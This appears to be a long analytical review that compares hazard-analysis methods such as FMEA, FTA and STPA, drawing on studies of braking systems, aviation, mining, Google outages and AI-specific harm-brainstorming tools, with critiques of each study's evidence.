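Sulaman and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their counts are enough to do it. The table gives an estimated total of 38 hazards (22 × 19 ÷ 11), and the diagram gives about 35.5 (22 × 21 ÷ 13). The two analysts found 30 between them, so they may have missed another five to eight. The formula holds only if the analyses were independent, all the hazards were equally easy to find, and the matching was correct, none of which is safe to assume here.

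**Independence.** The FMEA analyst had not seen the STPA results, but both analysts worked from the same description of the system, so both would miss whatever it left out. Neither found a hazard involving human error, which Sulaman and colleagues think may be because the system needs little human input. But a driver who relies on automatic braking might watch the road less, just as a doctor might relax when the sepsis alarm is silent. If neither analyst was likely to consider such hazards, the estimate does not include them.

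Shared habits can make an analysis look almost complete. Caseley and colleagues applied the same formula to two contractors competing for a British defence contract. Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, which implies a total of 67.5. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which implies about 47, only one more than they had found. The lists had probably improved, but both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so some of the overlap may reflect both missing the same kinds of hazard. A different auditor also matched the lists the second time.

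**Equal difficulty.** If some hazards are easy to find and others hard, both analysts will find mostly the easy ones, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated this for software in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. In one case, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of 20 defects in a document and an 8% chance of finding each of ten others. Together the inspectors found about 20 of the 30 on average, but the formula's estimate of the total was typically 21, which would have led them to think they had missed about one defect instead of ten.

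The formula can also overestimate the total when the methods tend to find different hazards. Suppose a system has 20 hazards in its parts and 20 in the interactions between them. One analyst finds 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 20 hazards, but only about six are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of over 60 instead of 40. FMEA starts from component failures and STPA from system-level losses, so this could have inflated the estimate for the braking system, though the similar types of hazard on the two lists suggest that the effect was not large.

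**Correct matching.** The estimate is sensitive to single matching decisions. Without the match that the second researcher added, the estimated number missed would rise from eight to about 11. The FMEA list includes an erroneous radar and camera, and the STPA list includes wrong input from the detection system, caused by a malfunctioning camera or radar. Each is supposedly absent from the other list, but they look like the same hazard, and matching them would reduce the estimate to about six.

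Chance adds more uncertainty. Webster and Kemp show that the simple formula's estimate is often too low when the overlap is small. Their estimator, in the form that *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) uses, suggests that the analysts missed about ten hazards, with a standard deviation of about six, so a range of five to eight is much too narrow. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors, because they ask only whether a document needs another inspection, and a poor estimate can still give the right answer to that. The figure for the braking system also seems best used this way, as a reason to bring in a third analyst rather than as a count of the hazards that analyst would find.

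### A fair test

In a fairer comparison, all participants would start with the same documents about one real system that none of them had analysed before. The sepsis algorithm would no longer be suitable for testing STPA, since its STPA results are public. The researchers could plant a few hazards to check recall, but would leave most of the design unchanged.

Several people should use each method, because one person's skill can easily affect the results more than the choice of method does. Sulaman and colleagues propose teams of three or four. The researchers should assign people to methods at random and train them until they can use their method properly. In the accident study, participants got a presentation and half an hour's practice on each method, which is enough for sorting factors but probably not for drawing a control structure from scratch. Comparing these groups with another that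 has the same time but no set method would show how much a method adds to ordinary expertise.

All participants should also have the same number of hours, including time to draw diagrams or fill in tables. If they note when they find each hazard, the researchers can see whether a method that is ahead after one day is still ahead after five. A small company might reasonably choose the faster method even if the slower one eventually finds more.

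The people who match the findings should not know which method produced them. Someone therefore has to rewrite all the entries in one style first, because a phrase such as "not provided" identifies an STPA entry. Before they start, the matchers also need a rule for when two entries count as one hazard, which might be that the same design change would remove both. Caseley and colleagues found broad entries the hardest to match. One contractor, for example, had written "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. Two matchers working separately would show how far the result depends on such judgements. Engineers who know the system could decide which entries are false alarms.

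The measure also has to account for severity. Suppose a system has 20 minor hazards and ten that could kill someone. Users of method A find 18 minor hazards and two deadly ones, while users of method B find ten of each. Both methods have a recall of 67%, but if a deadly hazard counts five times as much as a minor one, A scores 40% and B 86%. The weight of five is arbitrary, like the ratings in FMEA, so the researchers should choose it in advance and also report recall for deadly hazards separately, which here is 20% for A and 100% for B. They should not leave the severity ratings to the participants. The two defence contractors agreed on severity for only 23 of their 35 shared hazards, and they rated two of the others at opposite extremes, one choosing "negligible" and the other "catastrophic", although differences in design explained some of the disagreements.

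Finally, the assessors should not have invented any of the methods they compare. Sulaman and colleagues note that the people who had previously compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had helped to develop STPA. Their results may be right, but inventors know their method best and have the most to gain from a good result. The same concern applies when developers of AI-specific frameworks assess their own work.

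A test like this would be expensive. Salmon reports that analysing the data from one recent study of this kind took well over six months. Researchers with less money could use a smaller system or compare only two methods, but they should keep several analysts for each method and blind matching. Without those, they could not tell whether a difference came from the methods, the analysts or the person who compared the lists.

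## What comparisons in older industries have found

STPA was new in the 2000s, when FMEA and FTA had already been in use for decades. Its developers argued that automated systems had become too complex for the existing procedures, which is similar to the case made for AI-specific frameworks. Comparisons of STPA with FMEA and FTA are therefore the closest precedent for claims that these frameworks reveal failures older methods miss. Researchers have run such comparisons with students, mining staff and aviation specialists, but seldom with all the precautions a fair test needs.

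### Longer lists in a student experiment

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment that compared all three methods. At the University of Stuttgart, they randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, using a different method for each. An unusually able group would therefore have helped every method once. Before each task, the students had two hours of training in the method. They then had two hours to write down requirements that the software must meet to be safe. Each group merged its members' findings into one list per system, so the experiment produced nine lists, three for each method.

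| Measure | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall", mean | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Coverage of types of requirement, median | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Coverage of types of requirement, mean | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken, mean | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The three "recall" figures add up to 1, which indicates that they are not detection rates. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements reported with each method by the total reported with all three. If they had merged duplicates, a requirement on two lists would have counted towards both methods, and the figures would have added up to more than 1. Either no two groups wrote down the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total included duplicates. If it did, the figures measure only each list's share of all the entries. If all three groups had written down the same 20 requirements, and no others existed,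 each would have scored 0.333 instead of 1. A wrong requirement also counts as much as a right one.

In the experiment, the STPA lists were on average about 36% longer than the FMEA lists and nearly twice as long as the FTA lists. The STPA group wrote the longest list for every system. The shares for individual systems, calculated from the published means, medians and standard deviations, were 0.40 to 0.47 for STPA, 0.30 to 0.36 for FMEA and 0.18 to 0.30 for FTA.

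The statistical evidence for STPA's lead over FMEA is weaker than reported. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give a p-value of 0.021, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the methods did not differ. That figure matches a test that treats all nine shares as independent, but any two shares for a system determine the third. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. STPA's lead over FTA remains significant after the same correction, with a p-value of about 0.01.

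Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as those about missing feedback or wrong output, and measured coverage as the share of types each list included. Coverage is more informative because the same type can count for several methods, so all three could have scored 1. The typical STPA list still lacked three in ten of the types found in the experiment, although some types may not have applied to every system. The classification came partly from a book by Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may have favored that method.

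The STPA groups led in good part because they worked 23% longer than the FMEA groups. Per minute, they wrote only about 10% more. But the FMEA groups stopped well before the two hours were up, perhaps because they had run out of ideas, while the STPA groups used nearly all the time and might have continued. The students were also beginners, most with no background in safety analysis, so their results are weak evidence of how well an engineer with 20 years of FMEA experience would do.

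### Comparisons by STPA's developers

The best-known comparison with aviation practice comes from STPA's developers. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) examines the aerospace industry's standard guidance on safety assessment, which includes FMEA and FTA. A team at MIT used STPA to analyse the aircraft wheel brakes from the guidance's worked example and reported hazards that the example omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

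The comparison drew objections on a mailing list for safety engineers. Squair (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, pointed out that the MIT team had compared STPA with a worked example from the standard, and that other specialists had identified problems with that example as early as 1999. An example in a standard is meant to teach a procedure, so its writers may not have tried to find every hazard. Squair still agreed with the MIT team that the guidance concentrates too much on failures.

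Ladkin (2014), replying in the same discussion, described two reanalyses of an example from one of Leveson's books. In 2010 Daniel Jackson applied Alloy, a language for checking software designs, and found things that STPA had not. A member of Ladkin's own group then used another method and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed. This suggests that whoever analyses a published example last has an advantage, because they can start from everyone else's findings. The MIT team had that advantage with the wheel brakes, since it could start from the findings in the guidance. Ladkin's example was not the wheel brakes, so it does not show that the MIT analysis of them was incomplete.

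Ladkin agreed that FMEA and FTA, as aerospace companies commonly carry them out, miss hazards that need attention. One of his examples was a Boeing 777 that pitched without a command from its crew after leaving Perth in 2005. He thought the usual techniques could never have found the software error responsible. He disagreed with the MIT team mainly about the remedy. He thought engineers could do much better by adding completeness checks to FMEA and FTA, without learning a new model of accidents. If he is right, more careful use of FMEA would close some of the gap between it and STPA.

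The FAA, the American aviation regulator, later sponsored a larger evaluation, reported in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 FAA specialists and others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems. They found flaws that professional teams using the standard methods had overlooked, and everyone who answered said that STPA added value. However, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the participants gave their opinions after taking a course on the method. The results include no count of hazards and no list of anything the standard methods had caught that the participants missed. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably, but they already knew what the problems were.

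Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise 60 earlier uses of STPA, a few of which are better evidence than the survey. In one comparison from 2020, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, FMEA and FTA to a cooling system with automatic controls. The system had been involved in serious incidents that the teams didn't know about, and only the teams using STPA identified the critical design flaws behind them. The result therefore didn't depend on hindsight or on experts' opinions about which hazards are real. However, the summary omits the number of teams, the hours they spent and the false alarms they raised. The incidents also involved unsafe automation and wrong assumptions about operators, which are the kinds of problem STPA is meant to reveal, so another method might have done better on a cooling system with a history of cracked pipes.

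In another case, analysts using STPA identified 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour in an aircraft engine control system that had already passed the standard assessments and two years of flight tests. Similar systems on other aircraft, which regulators approved without STPA, later shut down both engines in two separate events. Thomas and Van Houdt write that the shutdowns happened exactly as the STPA analysis had predicted. Because the prediction came first, this is stronger evidence than a new analysis of an old example. It would be stronger if they had said how many of the other predicted problems occurred. They add that when later teams repeated the comparison on the same control system, those using STPA consistently found flaws that teams following the standard processes missed.

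A third case shows how the choice of reference list can decide a comparison in advance. Separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft with STPA and with functional hazard analysis (FHA), in which engineers ask how each function of a system could fail. The scenarios used for the comparison came from STPA, so FHA could at best have matched it. The researchers sorted unsafe coordination between controllers into nine categories. The FHA covered none of the scenarios in five categories and missed 55% of those in the other four, which implies that it covered about a quarter of the scenarios overall.

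Researchers with less at stake have also preferred STPA, so developers' enthusiasm can't explain all of the favourable results. Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), who worked outside MIT, concluded in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* that STPA was a better choice than FHA for systems that depend heavily on software. The largest claims, however, tend to come from the developers and from companies that have adopted the method. One company that Thomas and Van Houdt cite reported finding relevant hazards six times as fast with STPA as with standard techniques, whereas the Stuttgart students were only slightly faster per requirement.

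### Four methods in three mining workshops

Mining companies are introducing driverless trucks and remote-controlled plants, which remove some people from danger but create new risks of miscommunication between people and machines. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues asked which methods would help the industry find these risks. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. The workshops covered driverless haulage, automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant.

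In each workshop the participants tried four methods. They started with HAZID, a fairly loose discussion of what could go wrong, and most of them had used something like it before. They then used FMECA, followed by SAfER, in which analysts consider how people might really make a decision, for example by guessing, copying a colleague or putting it off. They finished with STPA. Each method got about 75 minutes, including the introduction.

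The results contain no comparison of how many hazards the participants found. Hassall and colleagues write only that each process "identified similar information", so the ranking of the methods comes from a survey in which 5 was the best score:

| Method | Effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

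These differences are too small to support a ranking. Nobody from the haulage workshop responded afterwards, and only two to five people responded from each of the other two, depending on the question. If one of the eight respondents had scored FMECA two points higher on every question, the gap between the lowest method and the highest would have nearly closed. The order of the methods also never changed, so participants came to STPA last, after discussing the same system for most of a day. They might have been tired by then, or better prepared. Hassall had also helped to develop SAfER, which came first.

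The participants' comments are more useful than their scores. They liked the diagram they had to draw for STPA because it made the team agree on who controlled what. They found it hard to keep FMECA focused on interactions between people and machines instead of on broken equipment. HAZID was easy, but some worried that it relied on people who remembered past events, which is a weakness when the system is new.

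Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was effective alone. They proposed a hybrid that starts with the diagram from STPA and adds parts of FMECA and SAfER, which would be another method to evaluate. Their conclusion is plausible, but the workshops did not test it. No group combined methods, and 75 minutes was too short to finish a SAfER analysis in any workshop. A method that looks incomplete after an hour might prove adequate after a week.

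### How much depends on the analyst

The Stuttgart and mining studies did not measure whether the same person would get the same results twice. Human factors researchers have tested this for several newer methods, including Net-HARMS, which analysts use to look for risks across a whole organisation and for further risks that arise when these interact. *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' results with their own earlier results and with an expert analysis. It found weak to moderate agreement in both comparisons, using the Matthews coefficient, which accounts for false alarms as well as hits.

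Another test compared STPA with Net-HARMS and EAST-BL, a method for finding broken links between tasks, people and information. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. The STPA users listed the most risks, as in Stuttgart, but consistency and accuracy were again weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. These results show why a longer list of risks is poor evidence of a better analysis, though a small study can easily miss a real difference between methods.

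Pooling several people's analyses seems to help a good deal. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared the results of two groups with an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly, but accuracy improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's results. The expert analysis was not an independent standard, because Dallat and Salmon had written it themselves and had helped to develop the method. Other experts judged that some of the participants' supposed false alarms might be credible risks, so the participants may have done better than their scores suggest.

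A simple calculation shows how pooling could have such a large effect. Suppose that ten analysts work independently, and that each has a 30% chance of listing any real hazard and a 5% chance of listing any false one. The result depends on the rule for merging their lists:

| Rule | Real hazards listed | False hazards listed |
|---|---|---|
| Use one analyst's list | 30% | 5% |
| Keep anything that at least one analyst listed | 97% | 40% |
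| Keep anything that at least two analysts listed | 85% | 9% |

Keeping every hazard that any analyst reports finds nearly all the real ones but lets in many false ones. Requiring a second analyst to agree removes most of the false ones, along with a modest number of real ones. In practice the gains would be smaller, because analysts are seldom fully independent. The two-analyst rule would also discard a hazard that only one person could know about, such as late readings that only a night nurse has seen. Given what Dallat and colleagues found about false alarms, it would be safer to have someone review the hazards that only one analyst reported than to delete them.

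Each list in the Stuttgart results combined the work of seven students, so one student working alone might have produced a much shorter list, whatever the method.

### Google's claim about preventable outages

Google has applied STPA to computer services, where failures are common enough that one could, in principle, measure whether the method prevents any. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains why the company's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, adopted the method. Its main example is an outage in 2021. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service may use, and an automatic program lowers the limit if a service consistently uses less. The program received usage figures that were far too low for a critical service, and calculated a limit well below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several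 weeks so that somebody could object, but it did not tell anyone that the change was pending. Nobody objected, and the lower limit caused a major outage when it took effect.

The example fits STPA well. An analyst would ask when the command to lower a limit could be unsafe, and then what could lead the program to give it. Two possible causes are wrong feedback about usage and a lack of feedback to any person about the pending change. FMEA could also have revealed the first problem, since "reports usage that is too low" is an ordinary failure mode of the part that measures usage. The second would be harder to find with FMEA, because a warning to staff that did not exist would not appear on a list of parts.

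The case shows how well STPA can explain an incident that engineers already understand, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not claim that anyone used it to find these flaws before the outage. As evidence of prevention, they report that Google has since analysed some of its most complex systems, found "hundreds of scenarios" and fixed problems before they caused outages. Each analysis took a matter of engineer-weeks. Klein (2025), a Google engineer, goes further in his talk *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* and says that his team has prevented major incidents.

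The claim that Google's engineers found real flaws is credible, because they know the systems and thought the flaws worth fixing. The number of incidents they prevented depends on how likely each flaw was to cause one, and neither account gives those probabilities. If they fixed 300 scenarios and each had a 1% chance of causing an outage in a given year, the work would prevent about three outages a year. At 0.01% each, it would prevent about one every 33 years. Neither account includes what the engineers would have found by spending the same weeks on Google's usual design reviews.

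Google could test the claim better than most organisations because it runs many similar services. It could choose at random which ones to analyse first, then compare their outages with those of the other services over the next few years. An easier test would be to record each team's scenarios, leave the less serious ones unfixed, and count how many later incidents were on the list.

### A second method or a second analyst

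The most consistent result across these studies is that the methods complement each other. When Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's braking system, each analyst found hazards that the other missed. In the Stuttgart study, even the method that produced the longest lists left out some types of requirement, and the mining participants valued different methods for different jobs. The developers' comparisons are the exception, because the developers report what STPA adds and seldom look for what it leaves out. For an organisation that already uses FMEA, the outsiders' results support adding STPA more clearly than replacing FMEA with it.

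STPA also takes more effort at first. The students needed more time for it, and the mining participants rated it the hardest to learn. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA project generally needs a facilitator with years of experience. This is reasonable advice, but it makes the method harder to test, because supporters can attribute any poor result to a lack of expertise. Experienced teams may well recover the extra time by finding design flaws earlier, as several companies in the FAA report say they did.

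Differences between analysts make all of these results harder to interpret. If individuals often miss most of the hazards in an expert analysis, some of the benefit of adding a second method may come from adding a second person. The braking study can't separate the two effects, because a different person used each method. To separate them, researchers would have to compare pairs in which both people use FMEA with pairs in which one uses FMEA and the other uses STPA, giving each pair the same number of hours. If the mixed pairs found more hazards, the second method would be worth its training costs. Otherwise, a company could get the same benefit by asking a colleague to repeat the FMEA without seeing the first one.

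## What trials on AI systems have found

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to image generators. One person led both analyses, unlike in the braking study. This removes most differences in skill, but whatever the analyst notices while using one method can turn up in the results of the other.

### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

The three STPAs later contributed to PHASE. The team also did an FMEA of each of the same stages, using the same interviews with developers and workshops with artists. Each FMEA took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, the same as each STPA.

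| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because they depend heavily on how the analysts divided the work. The FMEA of the training data covered six filtering steps, such as removing sexual images or non-English text. It listed three failures for each filter (not working at all, removing too little and removing too much), which make up 18 of its 22 entries. The STPA of the same stage covered only four of the six commands in its diagram, and the FMEA of the filmmaker's work covered three of seven steps.

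Both methods identified the obvious danger that sensitive or sexual material would get through the filters. Both also identified the less obvious danger that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The generator might then fail to draw what artists from those groups asked for. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this problem.

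Only STPA identified problems between teams. One was that safety requirements arrive too late. Another was that the product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images, because another team had designed it. The product team could then set the wrong limits on the model without finding out. The FMEA had no row for this because its rows were filters and models. A broader FMEA might have included "report filter results to the product team" as a step, but only if an analyst thought to add it, whereas analysts using STPA routinely check for feedback.

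The paper describes what STPA added but not what FMEA added, and the team did not match the lists entry by entry, as Sulaman and colleagues did for the braking system. A company therefore can't tell from the results what it would lose by using only one of the methods. The paper also doesn't estimate false alarms. The authors did the analysis themselves, none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their findings mainly against published research and news reports. They fairly describe the work as a proof of concept.

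The study's main conclusion is that unmodified FMEA and STPA can reveal social and ethical risks. In the FMEA of the training data, for example, 12 of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications. However, at the artists' workshops, a researcher presented a taxonomy of the social harms of technology and led a discussion of the harms that image generators might cause, and the team used what it learned there in both analyses. The study is therefore better evidence for combining an older procedure with a modern list of harms than for using the procedure alone.

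STPA also has some support on the most advanced general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the method can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

### Language models as assistants in STPA

Ten hours per stage is a lot for a small software team, and few developers know how to do STPA. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose that a language model do much of the listing while developers make the judgements. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o to demonstrate this on an app that recommends hiking trails.

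The model used a description of the app to list people and organisations with a stake in it, including indirect ones such as local businesses. The final list had 20 stakeholders. The model then suggested what each one valued and could therefore lose, which produced 145 losses. Next, it suggested conditions that could lead to each loss, generating 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Finally, it helped merge similar hazards, under human supervision, until 50 remained.

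The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard. The authors chose three hazards to pursue, adapted some of the suggestions and drew a control structure. They then looked for unsafe control actions in one part of it, the data scientists' decisions to change the app's language model or its instructions. This exposed a weakness in one of the new safeguards, a planned dashboard for monitoring the app. Nothing ensured that anybody would look at it, or would keep looking after too many false alerts. They added automated alerts, a process for reducing false ones, and a monthly check-in with the person responsible.

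That is a sensible improvement, and the authors say the exercise revealed many hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated. But 1,159 hazards take a long time to review. At one minute each, a developer would need more than 19 hours, longer than Rismani and colleagues spent on the entire STPA of one stage. Merging shortens the list but can hide distinctions. One of the 50 merged hazards is that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. These are two hazards, because a map of protected land would help with the first and a weather feed with the second. Another entry, that the system lacks a central dashboard, describes a missing safeguard rather than a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense.

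Hong and colleagues did not measure how many hazards the model missed. They had no list of hazards from independent experts, and nobody carried out STPA on the app without the model's help. A list of more than a thousand hazards looks complete even if it has a large gap. If the model had left out mountain rescue teams at the first step, none of the later steps would have covered what those teams could lose. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which would probably make better suggestions. To find out what current models miss, researchers would need to compare their lists with an expert's analysis of the same system, preferably unpublished, since a model may have learned a published analysis during training.

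### Tools that suggest harms to developers

Other researchers have built tools for developers who will never carry out a full hazard analysis. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) pairs each group of people that an AI system affects with each way the system could go wrong, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant. Crowd workers and a language model then describe how that failure might harm the group. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows developers related news reports, possible uses and possible harms as they write instructions for a language model. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) drafts a risk report for an AI model, using the documentation of similar models and recorded incidents. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studies teams instead of individuals. Such tools keep appearing.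 *RiskLens* (2026) reviews several of them, including BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 98 crowd workers; nine responsible-AI professionals | Crowd or language model alone; the professionals' own brainstorming | Crowd and model together covered more types of harm; all nine professionals saw harms they thought they would have missed |
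| Wang and colleagues | 42 Google employees | Unaided thinking; a guide made from Microsoft's harm-modelling questions and an AI harm taxonomy | About four more harms per person than with the guide; no significant difference in rated likelihood or severity |
| Rao and colleagues | 50 developers; then 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals | The risk sections of existing model documentation | 74% of the first group preferred the new report; developers and designers in the second study explained their choices better |
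| Govers and colleagues | 54 people in ten workshops | Brainstorming without AI help | Better assessments of a chatbot companion, but limited improvement for kidney allocation |

None of the baselines was FMEA, FTA or STPA. The closest were the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping, two older methods that Govers and colleagues borrowed from strategic planning. In a Futures Wheel, a team repeatedly asks what would follow if a trend took hold. In Empathy Mapping, it considers what a particular person would see, say and feel. Both methods structure a discussion, but neither requires the team to work through a system's parts or commands.

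**More harms, of unknown quality.** Wang and colleagues ran the most careful of these trials. Their participants first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used Farsight, a simpler version of it or the guide to examine a program that detects toxic text, and finally listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. Each tool had 14 users. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The guide's users listed slightly fewer. (Wang and colleagues write that the full version was more effective on every measure, but on this one the simpler version had the larger gain.)

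These gains in unaided thinking are better evidence than the four extra harms that people reported with a tool open. Farsight's users could keep any harm the language model had written if they agreed with it and would report it to colleagues, whereas the guide's users had to write every harm themselves. But participants did the last task straight after using the tool, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

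It is also unclear whether the additional harms were worth listing. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom were also authors of the study, rated 989 harms without knowing which tool had produced them, with three people rating each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, one participant had suggested that a wrong summary could damage journalists' reputations, and the three raters scored the severity of this harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Averages of such ratings are unlikely to reveal a difference between tools unless it is large, so the conclusion that the quality of the harms "remains consistent" is too strong.

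The tools did change how people searched. At first, most participants looked for ways the software could fail, which Wang and colleagues compare to FMEA. Afterwards, more of them began by considering who would use the software and for what, and more of Farsight's users considered harms that can occur when everything works, such as students cheating on homework. The guide had some of the same effects. STPA analysts also look for harm without a failure, so this may be an advantage over FMEA rather than over older methods in general. The study did not test FMEA itself, though, because participants were following their own habits rather than a worksheet they had learned to use.

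Buçinca and colleagues found that crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, tended to list different harms. For a hiring system, the crowd covered an average of 11.1 types of harm per affected group, GPT-3 covered 10.9, and the two together covered 13.6. But the combined set had six answers for each short scenario instead of three, and three more answers from the crowd might have added just as many types. The same difficulty arises with a second method and a second analyst. Comparing six answers from one source with three from each would show whether the gain came from the second source or from the extra answers.

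Only 7% of the answers were nonsense or described no harm, but the team had already asked for replacements for about 40% of the crowd's responses. The experiments produced 4,113 descriptions of harm for five systems, an average of more than 800 each. The professionals warned that with so many harms to review, developers would spend their time reading them instead of thinking of their own. The professionals disagreed about whether developers should see the list at the start or only after trying the task themselves.

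Model cards are documents in which developers describe an AI model, including its risks. Rao and colleagues found that only 14% of 450,000 cards mentioned risks, and in 96% of those the text was copied from a small set of other cards. To test their tool, RiskRAG, they hid the risk sections of popular cards and checked whether it could reproduce the contents from the cards of similar models. With their preferred settings, it retrieved 75% of the listed risks (its "recall"), and 20% of the risks it retrieved were on the list.

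The first figure measures recall only against the risks developers had already disclosed, most of which the tool recovered. If developers of similar models all overlook a risk, the tool can miss it too without lowering its score. The second figure is probably too harsh because developers also leave out relevant risks. When the authors examined ten of the most downloaded models, they judged most of the retrieved risks relevant, although the original cards had omitted them.

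In the second user study, participants chose between two AI models for a media company, first from a description and then after reading a risk report. With RiskRAG's report, developers named more risks and safeguards when they explained their choices. This is useful but expected, because the report had shown them more of both. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with ordinary model cards, but the difference was not significant.

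The kidney allocation result is a reason for caution in applying these findings to specialised systems. Most people can imagine how a chatbot companion might upset or mislead somebody, and a language model can add to their ideas. Deciding who receives a transplant involves medical and organisational details that a general suggestion is less likely to cover. With only 54 participants, Govers and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit, and better models may have more medical knowledge. But they would still need information about local practices, such as the night shift on a sepsis ward entering its readings in batches.

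### Usability and effectiveness

A tool that people like and can use may still leave their products unchanged. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how developers of such tools test them. They searched in late 2022, found 145 tools that met their criteria and selected 27, with 37 publications about them. The 27 included fairness software, documentation templates and workshop guides. Most evaluations tested usability, often with a few participants in an artificial setting.

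Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool brings about the change it is meant to achieve. Only two of the four studied it, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops, and both called what they studied "initial effectiveness". The third asserted that its guide was effective, and the fourth pointed out that measures of usability capture only part of what makes a project succeed. Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, not as a representative sample, so the share of all tools with such evidence could be higher or lower than four in 37.

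Madaio also helped to develop Farsight. The Farsight study goes further than most in the review because it measured what people could do after using the tool. Berman and colleagues would call this evidence of efficacy, meaning that a tool can work under favourable conditions. Evidence of effectiveness would require following real projects to see whether teams changed a design, delayed a release or had fewer incidents. One participant said that seeing the harms would make them reconsider whether to continue with a feature. Another felt anxious about misuses they could do little to prevent, but neither reaction shows what would have happened in an actual project.

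The older methods do no better by this standard. Rismani and colleagues analysed an illustrative image generator, and Hong and colleagues redesigned a trail app on paper. Neither team measured a change in a product that people use. Google's accounts of its own use of STPA do describe repairs to working systems, but they include no comparison.

Berman and colleagues also criticise evaluators for testing people alone when teams develop AI. Two years later, Govers and colleagues reviewed eight studies of AI tools for impact assessment and found that all the tools supported individuals and neglected how teams work together. This makes the new tools weaker substitutes for hazard analysis, because a developer reading suggestions alone has nobody to contradict them. In a HAZOP, the team can discover that the operator and the designer have different ideas of what a valve does.

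### AI-specific tools against older methods

None of these user studies compares an AI-specific tool with an older hazard analysis, adapted or not, and the image generator study compares two older methods with each other. A classroom experiment reported in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) comes a little closer to that comparison. Each student team completed one of three AI impact assessment forms for a hypothetical video chatbot, meant either for general use or for interviewing job candidates. The study found that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them, but all three forms were written for AI, so it did not test an older hazard analysis.

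Buçinca and colleagues write that their grid of affected people and AI errors gives a more comprehensive view than a system-centred method such as FMEA, but they did not carry out an FMEA of their hiring system. Hong and colleagues write that structured brainstorming tools, in which they include AHA! and Farsight, fall short in analysing a system's components and control structures, though they did not try either tool on the trail app. Both claims are plausible, because FMEA starts with parts and the new tools start with people.

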